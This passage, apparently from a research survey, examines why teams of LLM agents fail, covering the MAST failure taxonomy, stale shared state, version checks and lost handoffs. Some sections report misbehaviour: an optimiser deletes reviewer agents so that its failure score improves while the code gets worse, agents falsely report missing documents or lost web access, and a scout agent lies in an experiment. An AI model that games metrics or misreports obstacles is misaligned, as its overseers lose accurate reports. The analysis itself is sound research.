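**Step repetition** is the most common mode, at 15.7%. There are several reasons not to group it with lost information, even though an agent that forgets it has searched a directory will search it again. If forgetting were the usual cause, repetition would belong in that group and would triple its size.

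Some repetition is useful. *LAMB* (2026) calls an action redundant only if it reveals no new information, changes nothing relevant to the task and does not prepare a later step. Trying a locked door again is a failed retry if the agent still has no key but progress if it has found one, and both attempts can appear as identical text in the trace. MAST's definition also covers only unnecessary repetition, but the annotator has to decide what was necessary, often already knowing how the run ended.

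Sebin and colleagues found step repetition in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Repairing a computer system often requires checking the same measurement several times to see whether a fix has worked. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of their three models, repeated steps less in failed runs than in successful ones, so it may sometimes have failed because it checked too little.

Repetition is more closely linked with failure when it is counted more strictly. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated only if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Repetition occurred in 44 of 134 household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, and 30 of those 44 failed. Among tasks with repetition, 61 of 64 failed in a map-reading test and 44 of 51 in a cooking test. The researchers use repetition as a signal that the agent needs help, not as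 proof of failure. These counts don't show that repetition causes failure, since an agent may repeat itself because it is stuck on a task it could not have solved anyway.

When an agent does repeat itself needlessly, it may have the full history in front of it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a record of a failed action changes the chance that a model will write the same action again. If *C* is the context before the attempt, *a* the action that fails and *o* the resulting error message, the corrective gain is

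*G* = log *π*(*a* | *C*) − log *π*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

where *π* is the probability that the model assigns to the action. A positive *G* means that the failure record makes a repeat less likely, as the designers of agent software intend. All six small models had a negative average gain. When Gumaan compared four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

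Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the action had worked. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the action's text in the context, which the models tended to copy. Deleting the failed attempt multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. A short description of the failure, without the text of the failed call, removed 76% of the effect.

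The same model may therefore repeat a step because the record of its earlier attempt is present or because that record is missing. Only the second case is lost state, and neither requires a new goal. The models in this experiment had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect weakened with size, so it may explain little of the repetition in larger models. Still, the experiment shows that an annotator can't infer forgetting from repetition alone.

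**Unaware of termination conditions.** An agent that continues after it should have stopped (12.4%) may not know that the work is complete, may never have received the stopping rule, or may know both and continue anyway. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in an earlier account of the fault-diagnosis runs, favour the first explanation, taking confusion about when to stop as a sign that agents lose track of their "macro-state", or overall position in the task. Kimi-K2 sometimes stopped just short of a solution and sometimes looped without end, which fits this explanation because an agent with a poor sense of its progress could make both mistakes. But the runs were not designed to test that explanation, and an agent could also loop because its instructions never defined a finished diagnosis.

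**Fail to ask for clarification** (6.8%) looks like a state failure because it begins with incomplete information, but that information may never have been in the team's context. If a user asks for "a report" without naming a format, the goal record matches the request exactly and is still insufficient. The agent fails by going ahead without asking. It may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and guessed.

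**Reasoning–action mismatch** is the second most common mode, at 13.2%. The agent's stated reasoning points to one action and it takes another. Taken at face value, the fault is in *f*, the step from beliefs and goals to action, rather than in *b* or *g*. The maze agent that correctly reported a wall and then walked into it failed in a similar way. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action, so a hidden change of goal could look the same. The mode was present in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, where the agent often identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. A redundant command suggests a faulty *f* more than a changed goal, since it serves no goal.

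The MAST counts can't show whether lost state or goal shift is more common, because the undecidable group is so large. The two clearer groups are nearly equal, at 7.75% and 8.9%, and moving one large failure mode from the undecidable group into either of them would reverse the gap or greatly widen it.

### Verification

The three verification modes account for 23.5% of recorded failures and cover how a team checks its work and decides that it has finished. They seldom show how the error got into the work. A tester that approves a PDF export when the user wanted CSV has verified incorrectly, but the coder may have produced a PDF because a shortened note left out the CSV requirement or because it chose the format itself.

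These modes can also create lost state. Once a tester reports that an unfinished job is done, every agent that trusts the report has a false belief about the project. This may partly explain why incorrect verification is so much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap is built in, though, because a tester's approval of the final answer counts as an error only when the run fails.

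### What three traces show

Cemri and colleagues published examples that help show what a label covers. In one, a team of agents works on a word problem about goats and cows. The agents find the correct answer, 4,500, but keep working and finally give 5,500, which answers a different question.

An annotator could call this derailment, because the final answer does not address the question. The team also failed to stop once it had the answer, and nobody caught the error at the end. A short mathematical dialogue normally keeps the original problem in the context, and the correct result was there too, which rules out the simplest kind of information loss. But the agents did not necessarily adopt a new goal. They may have misread the question on a second look and still been trying to answer it. If they had restated the question just before giving 5,500, the trace would show whether they had misread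 it or changed goals.

In another trace, the conversation restarts partway through a job in HyperAgent, a team of agents that repairs bugs in existing software. If the new conversation opens with the complete bug report, the agents still have their goal record but have lost the record of which files they searched and which repairs they tried. They will probably repeat some of that work, and the trace will then also show step repetition. If the new conversation opens with only a summary of the bug report, the goal record may be damaged too. MAST counts both cases as "conversation reset".

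In the clearest example of a failure between agents, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to sign in to an account on a simulated phone. The phone agent can see which form of username the login requires but does not tell the supervisor. The supervisor keeps supplying the wrong username without asking what is wrong, and the task fails after repeated attempts. Both agents are still working toward the login, so state is lost while the goal stays intact. This one failure also receives at least three labels: withholding by the phone agent, failure to ask by the supervisor, and repetition by the pair.

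One missing fact can therefore raise the count of several modes, which helps explain why some modes tend to occur together. The strongest correlation between two modes in the MAST data is 0.63, so even in that pair, one mode accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other (0.63² ≈ 0.40). Most of the labels carry separate information, but adding up their shares does not give a count of separate causes.

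### How much of "inter-agent misalignment" needs two agents

Despite the category's name, most failures in MAST's second category, inter-agent misalignment, can occur with only one agent. An agent working alone can derail, act against its own reasoning, restart a conversation with a user or proceed with an unclear request. These four modes account for 29.6 of the category's 32.3 percentage points. Only information withholding and ignored input require a second agent, and together they account for 2.75 points.

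Sebin and colleagues' results support this. In a single fault-diagnosis agent that exchanges messages with its tools, they found derailment, failure to ask for clarification, and mismatches between reasoning and action. They therefore describe the category more broadly, as failures in how agents communicate with one another or with their environment. In the MAST traces, these problems may well have started in an exchange between agents, such as a vague message that misled another agent, but the label alone is not evidence that they did.

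Conversely, a design decision in MAST's first category can cause trouble between agents. MAST classes loss of conversation history as a system design problem, yet an agent that has lost other agents' messages will fail to coordinate with them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents with private contexts, leaves out lost history, conversation resets and step repetition on the grounds that they presuppose a shared process. But an agent can still lose its private context, as the inbox agent did after compaction.

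This affects comparisons between systems. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that some modes in the category can't occur unless agents communicate, so a system with less communication will have fewer of them by construction. Merging two agents into one would remove all withholding between them but might leave the same derailments.

### The same team with two models

The ChatDev framework simulates a small software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Cemri and colleagues labelled 200 ChatDev runs. In 100 of them the agents ran on CodeLlama, a coding model Meta first released in 2023, and in the other 100 they ran on a more capable Qwen coding model.

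| Mode | Runs with CodeLlama | Runs with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 |
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 |

Derailment and lost history both became much rarer with the better model, which fits the idea that some of CodeLlama's runs derailed because the agents had lost their instructions. This could explain at most 46 of the 76 derailed runs, because only 46 runs had a recorded loss of history. At least 30 runs derailed without one. At least 22 runs must have had both problems, because 76 + 46 − 100 = 22. Lost history could explain more than half of the derailments, or none of them, since a better model may simply be better at both remembering and staying on task.

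Repetition hardly changed. With Qwen, 96 runs showed repetition and only one showed lost history, so at least 95 runs repeated steps with no recorded loss of history. This is the best evidence in the MAST data against treating repetition as a sign of forgetting. The agents could still have overlooked earlier steps that were in their context. ChatDev's workflow may also cause repetition, because it takes every project through a set sequence of discussion, coding and review. A workflow that requires another review when nothing has changed will produce repeated steps with almost any model.

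The comparison also means that MAST's percentages have dated more than its definitions. Most of the models in the data are from 2024 and early 2025, and a single change of model reduced derailment by a factor of eight. Sebin and colleagues found no lost history in 100 runs with Gemini-3-Flash. Its failed runs contained 2.6 different failure modes on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so developers using the better model also had fewer problems to disentangle. Those runs involved different tasks and a different kind of agent, so their results cannot be compared directly with MAST's percentages, and models have improved again since.

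### Are better context and protocols enough?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better context or communication protocols alone will often fail to fix inter-agent misalignment, and that agents also need deeper "social reasoning", the ability to work out what other agents know and need. Albayaydh and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their synthesis. The login trace makes it plausible, because a phone agent that better understood the supervisor's position would have mentioned the username format without being asked.

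The paper's own experiments test the claim only indirectly. In ChatDev, the researchers first rewrote the role descriptions, for instance so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. With the same underlying model, the share of programming tasks completed rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A second change raised it to 40.6%. The main text describes this change as an added check of the program against the task's overall objective, while the appendix describes a new workflow in which work can loop back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer is satisfied. These may be parts of the same change, but a reader can't tell which part produced the gain.

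The team still failed at almost 60% of the tasks, which is the main support for the view that such fixes fall short. The evidence is weak both for that view and for the claim that the fixes help. The three percentages are exactly what 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 would give, and if the test was that small, even the larger gain could be due to chance. The experiment also did not include an agent with better social reasoning. Two modest repairs left many failures, but this does not show that no repair of this kind could remove them.

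In a later tutorial, the same group used MAST labels to debug a small team of agents built with the LangChain toolkit (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, November 2025). They made the agents stateful, so that each kept a memory between turns, and replaced a redundant agent with one the team had lacked. Performance rose by 53% with the same language model. Memory is a matter of context, so this counts against the original claim, but the group made both changes together, and adding the missing agent may have mattered more.

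Sebin and colleagues contrast this 53% with a gain of about 15.6% from manual changes such as better prompts, and conclude that structural changes to memory and control are more effective. The figures do not support so sharp a contrast. The 15.6 is a gain in percentage points, from 25.0% to 40.6%, and it comes from ChatDev's second change, which involved more than better prompts. The relative improvement is 62%. The tutorial describes its 53% as a gain over the initial design, which suggests a relative figure. If so, the ChatDev gain was slightly larger.

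In a further case study, Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, let a program called OpenEvolve rewrite a team of three agents, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. After each rewrite, it scored the new team by the number of MAST failures in its traces:

score = 1 / (1 + failures per trace)

The original team had 38 failures in six tasks, about 6.3 per task, for a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds, OpenEvolve had raised the score to 0.50, equivalent to one failure per task. The most effective change was giving each agent a narrower prompt, for example telling the coder to produce only code and not to plan, review or explain. OpenEvolve also added a fourth agent to verify the work and addressed each message to a particular agent, so agents no longer read every message.

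All of these change prompts, protocols or team structure, and none gives a model new social abilities. Cemri and colleagues now recommend strict handoff formats, compulsory clarification and acknowledgements for inter-agent misalignment, although they had doubted that protocols would be enough for this category. However, the score improves when a team has fewer labelled failures, even if its programs are no better. When the researchers let OpenEvolve change the number of agents, it deleted the reviewing agents. The verification failures disappeared from the traces, but the code got worse.

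The results support a narrower version of the original claim, that changes to context and protocol can remove many recorded failures, at least in small teams with weak starting designs. It is unclear from the MAST labels how many failures come from agents that had the right facts and instructions, because the labels for derailment and disobeyed instructions cover both agents that had lost the instruction and agents that still had it.

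## Working from outdated copies of shared state

MAST has no label for an agent that works from an outdated copy of a shared file, yet this can happen whenever agents work in parallel. One agent reads the file, another changes it, and the first then acts on the version in its context. No agent failed to send information. The first agent's copy was correct when it read the file but became outdated while it was reading other files, planning and writing code.

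Database engineers and processor designers dealt with a similar problem decades ago, and several projects now adapt their remedies to teams of agents. The remedies don't carry over completely, because the old text stays in a language model's context after the file has changed.

### Missing an update

Guo and colleagues consider an agent out of sync at time *Tk* if it does not know about an update, its belief state differs from the true state (*Bk* ≠ *Sk*), or work that it bases on *Bk* fails in *Sk*. An agent that has missed only a corrected typo therefore counts as out of sync. Taken literally, the second condition covers almost every agent, since few have an entire codebase in context. The agent has recovered once its belief state matches the true state again at a later time (*Bn* = *Sn*).

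Their benchmark, SyncBench, is narrower because it includes only mismatches that make something fail. The researchers built it from the edit histories of 21 Python projects on GitHub. For each function, they treated the current version as correct and went back through older versions until one made the project's tests fail. This produced 24,332 cases, of which 8,461 passed quality filters and 300 went into the evaluation. In half of the 300, the old code is in a dependency that the tested code imports, so the agent has to trace the error further. Each agent had 30 turns to run commands, propose a repair or question a collaborator, which was another language model that had the history of the update and the correct solution.

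The seven models, all from 2024, mostly failed. Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered in 28% of the tasks and the two Llama 3.1 models in less than 3%. Finding the outdated code was often easier than repairing it. In the simpler half of the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B located the outdated function 60% of the time but recovered only 18.7% of the time. It therefore repaired at most 31% of the functions it had found.

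The agents could have asked for the answer, but they spent less than 5% of their turns questioning the collaborator. With a collaborator available, GPT-4o found the right file in 39% of tasks instead of 14%, but its recovery rate rose only from 4% to 8%.

These rates partly measure programming skill. SyncBench represents the agent's belief as old code in the repository, so an agent that understands exactly what has changed must still write code that reproduces the original test results. The benchmark is also easier than real work in one respect, because every task comes with a failing test that shows something is wrong, whereas the coder that saved its CSV export under an old file name had no such warning.

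There are no published results for newer models on this test, but Anthropic ran a related experiment in August 2026. It had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game in a shared repository. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their pull requests, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its pull requests while also working on files that other agents had written.

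A completed pull request is weak evidence that an agent worked from the current code, because version control software detects two edits to the same lines but accepts a new function that calls an existing one whose behavior has changed since the agent last read it.

### Agreeing with teammates and with the world

Two agents can agree with each other and both be out of date. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes four agents repairing a bug in the web framework Django. The agent writing a database migration and the agent writing test data both read version 3 of a shared schema, which specifies the database PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. The migration and the test data are consistent with each other, but both are for the wrong database. Comparing either agent's belief with the current schema would reveal the error, which a comparison between the two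 agents' beliefs would miss.

No agent can keep up with every change, so it helps to know which ones it can safely miss. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition: an agent can guarantee a correct action only if all the situations that look the same to it have at least one correct action in common. Let *y* be everything the agent has observed and *C*(*x*) the set of valid actions in situation *x*. Then the condition is

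∩ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations *x* that would produce *y*

In the CSV example, the coder has read reports.py and received no updates since. A colleague may have renamed the file to report_views.py, but the coder's context is the same whether or not that happened. Each filename works in only one of these cases, so the coder can't determine by reasoning alone where to save. If the colleague had corrected a typo instead of renaming the file, saving to reports.py would still be right, and the coder wouldn't need to know about the change. Listing the directory is valid whether or not the file has been renamed, which is why it is useful to look again before writing.

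Heng tested the condition with tasks in which three teams apply, revert and reapply changes to a shared setting. With the last event hidden, three different histories produce the same log, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. The same model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event and between 12 and 17 when it couldn't, whether it reasoned for longer, took votes or split into roles. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. The theorem implies chance performance here, so the experiment mainly illustrates that the usual ways of improving an agent do little to make up for a missing fact.

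Agents can also have all the information they need and still produce parts that do not fit together. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of one steel beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If the conversion between millimetres and inches uses 25 instead of 25.4, a check between those two agents finds nothing, because 1,000 mm becomes 40 inches and then 1,000 mm again. Only converting the length through all three units exposes the mistake, because the 1 m beam comes back as 1.016 m.

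In tests where agents with separate views merged related vocabularies, 9 of 40 merges gave two different things the same identity. A check of the whole network caught all nine errors, but checks between pairs of vocabularies caught none of them.

Agents can exceed a shared limit even when none of them makes an individual mistake. Heng gave a team of three agents a joint allowance of 20 command runs. Each run had a good reason, but the team exceeded the allowance in all five trials. When the current count was displayed, four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the software refused the 21st run, no team could exceed the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per version is a small sample, but outdated information is a poor explanation for the overruns by teams that had the live count. Heng's remedy is to give the limit an owner that can enforce it.

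### Checking versions before a write

The database remedy for outdated reads is to let everyone work freely and check for changes at the end, a method called optimistic concurrency control. Khan's S-Bus, a server that sits between agents and their shared files, applies it to the schema example as follows. When the migration agent reads the schema, the server records that this agent received version 3. The schema then moves to version 4. When the agent submits its migration, the server compares every version in its record with the current one and accepts the work only if

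*v*read(*k*) = *v*now(*k*) for every other file *k* that the agent has read

Since 3 ≠ 4, the server refuses the migration. The agent reads the schema again, rewrites its work for SQLite and resubmits it.

A simpler check that compared only the version of the file the agent is writing would accept the PostgreSQL migration, because nobody else had changed the migration file. Heng also concludes from the theory that the software must record what each agent read. Otherwise, it can't reject a steel order whose price comes from an earlier design of the beam.

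Khan measured how often four GPT-4o-mini agents wrote from outdated copies while designing the parts of a data pipeline at the same time. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) were based on a version that had since changed, compared with none of 638 with it on. The check rejected about 15 write attempts per run, in runs with 16 intended writes.

A version number rises with every edit, including edits that make no difference to the reader, so the 92% does not show how much of the work was wrong. Khan did not measure whether the designs suffered. Under Heng's condition, many of those refusals may have been unnecessary.

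Refusals become a serious obstacle when many agents write to the same file. With 16 agents, the server refused 85.6% of attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent has about a 54% chance of getting its work accepted within five tries (1 − 0.856⁵ ≈ 0.54) and needs 20 tries to reach 95%.

The check also does not make the accepted contributions agree. In another of Khan's tests, four agents wrote to one shared document, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. A judge model found contradictions in all 90 documents with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. Retrying let more of the agents' contributions into the document, where they could conflict. For example, one agent might set equities at 65% and the next at 60%.

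Developers can get this protection without a special server. Khan ran the same workload on S-Bus and on the standard databases PostgreSQL and Redis, and none of the three accepted an outdated write in more than 427,000 conflicts. S-Bus saves agents from declaring what they have read by reconstructing it from their requests.

### Withdrawing old copies and limiting their age

A version check catches an outdated read only when the agent tries to write, after it has done the work. Processors flag outdated copies earlier. Each core keeps copies of memory in its own cache, and when one core changes a value, the hardware marks the other cores' copies as invalid. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts the standard protocol for this, MESI, to agents and shared documents. MESI is named after the four states a copy can have: modified, exclusive, shared or invalid.

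Suppose the coder and the tidying agent each hold a copy of the reports page, both marked "shared". When the tidying agent starts to edit, its copy becomes "modified" and the coder's becomes "invalid". Once the tidying agent commits its edit, its copy returns to "shared". The coder has to fetch the page again before using it. Only one agent can hold a modified copy at a time, and version numbers can only rise.

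Parakhin adds a limit of *K* steps on how long an agent may rely on an outdated copy. This protects an agent that never tries to write or has missed the invalidation message. The agent can still do up to *K* steps of wrong work, so a small *K* makes sense for a file that other agents edit often. Parakhin connects the limit with MAST's "loss of conversation history", but outdated copies and lost history overlap only partly as problems, because fetching a document again doesn't restore instructions that existed only in lost messages.

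The main reported benefit is lower cost. If software sends the full text of a document to every agent at every step, five agents working for 50 steps with a document of 8,192 tokens receive 5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged text. With invalidation, agents fetch the document only after a change. For *n* agents, *S* steps and *W* writes, Parakhin proves that the cost falls by a factor of at least

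*S* / (*n* + *W*)

With four agents, 40 steps and two writes, the ratio is 40 / 6 ≈ 6.7, a saving of 85%. In simulations, the saving was 95%. The simulations used no language model, so they show how much text the agents would receive, not whether their work would improve.

### Old text in the prompt

Unlike a processor core, which can't use a cache entry that the hardware has marked invalid, a language model processes its whole context at every step, including file contents it retrieved an hour ago. Marking those contents invalid in the coordinating software doesn't remove them from the context. In response to a related objection about cost, Parakhin notes that modern agents often hold only a reference to a document and retrieve the text when they need it. But after the first retrieval, the text is usually in the conversation too.

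Version checks have the same gap, because they compare version numbers, not the content the agent relied on. Khan found that agents had fetched only 26% of the shared items they referred to in the same step as the reference. The rest came from earlier in the conversation. S-Bus records earlier reads, so it can still reject work based on an old fetch. It can't do so if the agent has since fetched the new version but still reasons from the old one, which is the single-agent failure called state drift. It also can't if the old content arrived by a route the server doesn't track, such as a teammate's message.

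Khan designed a difficult test to expose this gap in a program meant to close it. Whenever an agent mentioned a shared file without fetching it, the program fetched the current version for the agent. This updated the server's record, so the check passed. But the program did not make the model rewrite its answer, so the final files were as corrupted as they were without any check.

An agent can't remove old text from its context, but software can add a correction. Heng tested this in τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, by undoing a change the agent had already made without telling it. Agents whose software checked only each new action scored 0.07 on average because they assumed the job was finished. When the software detected the reversal and sent the agent one message about it, the agent redid the change in all 15 episodes. The message acts on *b* directly, whereas a refused write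 or an invalid mark does so only if it leads the agent to read again.

### When outdated agents did less damage

Khan found that shared work was corrupted less often when one agent had outdated information than when all agents were up to date, the opposite of what one would expect. Four agents worked on programming tasks in a single shared file. In the stale condition, one of them stopped fetching the file after the fifth step and worked from a copy made at the start. It still submitted its work with the current version number, so every version check passed. A judge model rated the result as corrupted in 145 of 499 stale runs (29.1%) and in 203 of 500 runs where all agents were up to date (40.6%). A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0002), although the stale runs did worse in 6 of the 20 tasks.

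Khan explains this by saying that the up-to-date agents all read the same half-finished work and tried the same next step, so they duplicated one another's work, while the agent with the old copy was still working on the original problem and covered something else. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic has seen similar behavior without any outdated information. In an early version of its game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code.

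If that explanation is right, the result depends on four agents competing for one file with no division of labour. Old information would have helped because it made one agent different from the others, and assigning each agent a different part would achieve the same thing without the errors that old information causes. The finding gives no reason to expect agents with outdated information to do better on teams where each has its own part and relies on the others' work, as in the schema example.

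Khan also tested teams in which each agent owned a separate file. The judge rated all 300 runs with enforced fresh reads as coherent, and all 300 without them. A test that every run passes can't detect a difference, so this is weak evidence that staleness is harmless. The judge in both experiments was GPT-4o-mini, and nobody had compared its coherence ratings with those of human experts.

### Shared records in practice

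Developers' bug reports suggest that problems with stored context are common outside experiments. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects and identified 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. The three most frequent causes were memory problems, faulty workflows and faulty connections to tools. Memory problems include more than outdated shared files, so this ranking doesn't show how common desynchronization is. Developers are also more likely to report visible failures. In one report reproduced in the paper, a manager agent sent structured data to a component that accepted only plain text, which causes an immediate error. If an agent finishes its work from an old copy without an error, developers may never report it.

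The largest published example of agents losing and regaining a shared view of a project's state is Anthropic's September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the computer-checkable language Lean. Anthropic's account says that several early attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the project's state. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

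The attempt succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements to be proved. The graph links each statement to the smaller ones it relies on, so an agent can look up which unproved statements are ready for work instead of having to remember. Each statement and its proof also have separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same file.

In November, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. According to Martin, one lead agent and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox, used a shared PostgreSQL database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The developers chose a database partly because its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from all the agents. If two helpers see the same unclaimed statement and both try to claim it, a transaction can let one succeed and show the other that it has been taken.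 The agents kept the proofs in a Git repository. Each agent wrote on its own branch and submitted its work to a common main branch, where a grader checked it.

Agents can still hold outdated copies with the database, because a query result stays in an agent's context while the database changes. But the database gives every agent a current record to consult, and it makes the claim depend on that record even if the agent's own list is old.

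The team finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first proof. It is unclear how much of this is due to the database, because the agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and Anthropic reports no comparison run without the database. Mathematics in Lean also suits this way of working unusually well. If another agent changes a lemma so that a proof no longer follows from it, the proof stops compiling, which alerts the agent working on it. An agent that saves an export function under an old file name gets no such warning, because the function still compiles.

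## Facts and instructions lost between agents

After a file changes, any agent with access can open the current copy. But much of what a team knows has no shared copy. It is in one agent's context, and other agents learn of it only by asking or by reading a message sent to them.

As in the CSV example, the missing item may be a fact, such as a file's new name, or an instruction, such as the required format. The same sentence can be a fact for one agent and an instruction for the next. In a customer-records test from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist about a discount and learned that an official review limited price protection to 12 months and capped renewals at 7%. These limits were information to the coordinator but constraints for the agent that recorded the deal. The coordinator never passed them on, and the finished record failed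 the check for them.

### Teams without a shared workspace

That test is one of 488 scenarios in which each agent works for a different principal, the person or organization it represents. Each agent runs in a sealed container with its own documents and tools, has a directory of the other agents, and can reach them only through a message channel. The scenarios range from legal teams with a shared goal to buyers and sellers with opposed interests. The agents ran on 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

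The researchers derived A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure modes, from more than 2,500 recorded runs. Software did most of the tagging, and people checked the tags that mattered most. The researchers claim only to show which failures occur, not how often, so the cases below are evidence of mechanisms only.

Several of the failure modes concern "grounding", where an agent is wrong or out of date about what information another agent has. In one mode, an agent asks another agent about files that only the asking agent has. A lead agent on a legal team briefed a specialist on a confidential memo and asked for an analysis. The specialist replied that it had only an investigation summary and had never received the memo, which let the lead see the mistake. Other specialists answered such requests from assumptions in their instructions and didn't mention that they lacked the document, so the lead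 could mistake a guess for a finding.

An agent can also ask the right colleague but not wait for the answer. In a dispute over market shares, the specialist with the key expert report was itself waiting for another agent's figures. By the time it sent its assessment, the lead had filed the memorandum and the channel had closed. Larger teams filed without a reply in a larger share of runs, as one would expect if any reply can be late. If each reply had a 10% chance of missing the deadline, at least one would be missing in 10% of runs with one colleague and in 34% of runs with four (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

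In the third mode, the lead declares a document missing when it is absent from the lead's own folder but a colleague has it. One lead, drafting a fee letter, reported that the commitment letter was "not available for review". The team's communications analyst had it, and the lead had contacted none of its three colleagues. In a zoning case, the only other agent on the team had the missing excerpts. The researchers point out that an outsider can't tell such a mistake from a deliberate lie without the logs of what each agent held and did.

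The wording of the task strongly affected whether a lead asked its colleagues. Leads tended to write to colleagues when the assignment named the documents those colleagues held, and often wrote to nobody when it did not, even though the directory listed the same agents. One lead reasoned that the others had "no role in this deliverable". The leads that wrote to nobody did not know that a colleague had something they needed, and they did not ask to find out.

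The final scores barely reflect these problems. The zoning report scored 0.91 out of 1 and the market-share memorandum 0.95, because the graders mostly assessed the finished document, which a lead agent can write well from its own files.

### Claims that nobody re-checks

Messages that do arrive can be wrong. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source, or queried it again, to check another agent's factual claim, although agents did repeat calculations and compare claims with their own records. The design partly explains this, since an agent can't open a file in another agent's container. But it could have asked the other agent for the exact passage, or asked a third agent.

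In one test, a team had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the web. That agent's built-in browsing tool failed twice, so it told the lead that it had no web access. It never tried a command-line request, which worked for a different agent in the same position. The lead accepted the false report without question, and the team scored zero.

An unchecked claim can do more damage when the agents' interests conflict. In an escrow dispute, the platform's agent noticed that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers, but still accepted the seller's claim that the parcel's postcode matched the order. The seller's own record showed a different postcode, which would have entitled the buyer to a refund. The platform put the money on hold instead.

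Agents verified claims when the procedure required it. In one test, an agent handed a trained model to another for release, and the rules called for a numerical comparison. The first comparison failed by a wide margin, the model's owner submitted a corrected version, and later rounds passed with no difference.

Stronger models can discount an unreliable source without checking its claims directly, provided that other agents report on the same facts. In a test by Anthropic, a listener agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the web test, no other agent could have contradicted the false report.

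### When the team has all the facts

A team of agents can hold every fact it needs and still decide wrongly. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, a design psychologists use with human groups. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, for example in hiring or property buying, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but facts that only individual agents hold decisively favour the better one.

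Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time (5/16). The weakest groups did worse than that, so the shared facts were leading them to the wrong answer.

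The agents all wanted the best choice but were wrong about which one it was. An agent may never have mentioned its decisive fact, or the others may have kept to the consensus after hearing it. Cemri and colleagues would label the first case information withholding and the second ignored input. The scores do not distinguish between them. Anthropic notes that making agents more trusting would not be a general solution, because an agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter is easier for a lying scout to mislead.

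Misunderstanding what other agents know may explain only a minority of these failures. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) took 242 MAST traces labelled with inter-agent misalignment and tried to turn each into a clear question about what another agent knew, believed or intended. They could do this for only 39 (16%). In one of these, a supervisor offers an account password to the agent for the music service Spotify, but the agent needs an access token.

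The 16% figure is rough because 217 of the 242 traces came from a single framework, MetaGPT, and a trace counted only if it contained enough evidence to identify a better action. The figure may therefore miss failures that depended on information held by another agent but left no such evidence. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that most failures in this MAST category can occur without a second agent.

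*CooperBench*, a benchmark for coding agents that work together in real open-source projects, found that success fell by 30% on average when agents worked together instead of alone. It gives three explanations, two of which concern lost facts. Agents send vague, late or inaccurate messages, and they have wrong expectations about what their colleagues plan or have seen. The third explanation is that agents break their commitments. This also leaves a colleague with a false belief, because it had good reason to expect the promised work. The agent that broke the commitment may have lost the record of it or moved on to something else.

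### One instruction, several handoffs

A²-Failures includes a failure mode called scope distortion, in which an agent delegates part of its task and drops, narrows or broadens a constraint, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. The receiving agent may then follow its own instructions exactly and still do something that the principal never authorized.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a wider class of such failures "constraint drift". They write that a constraint has force if it is available when an agent acts, tied to the permission the agent is using, checkable against what the action will do, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. Drift occurs when any of these properties weakens.

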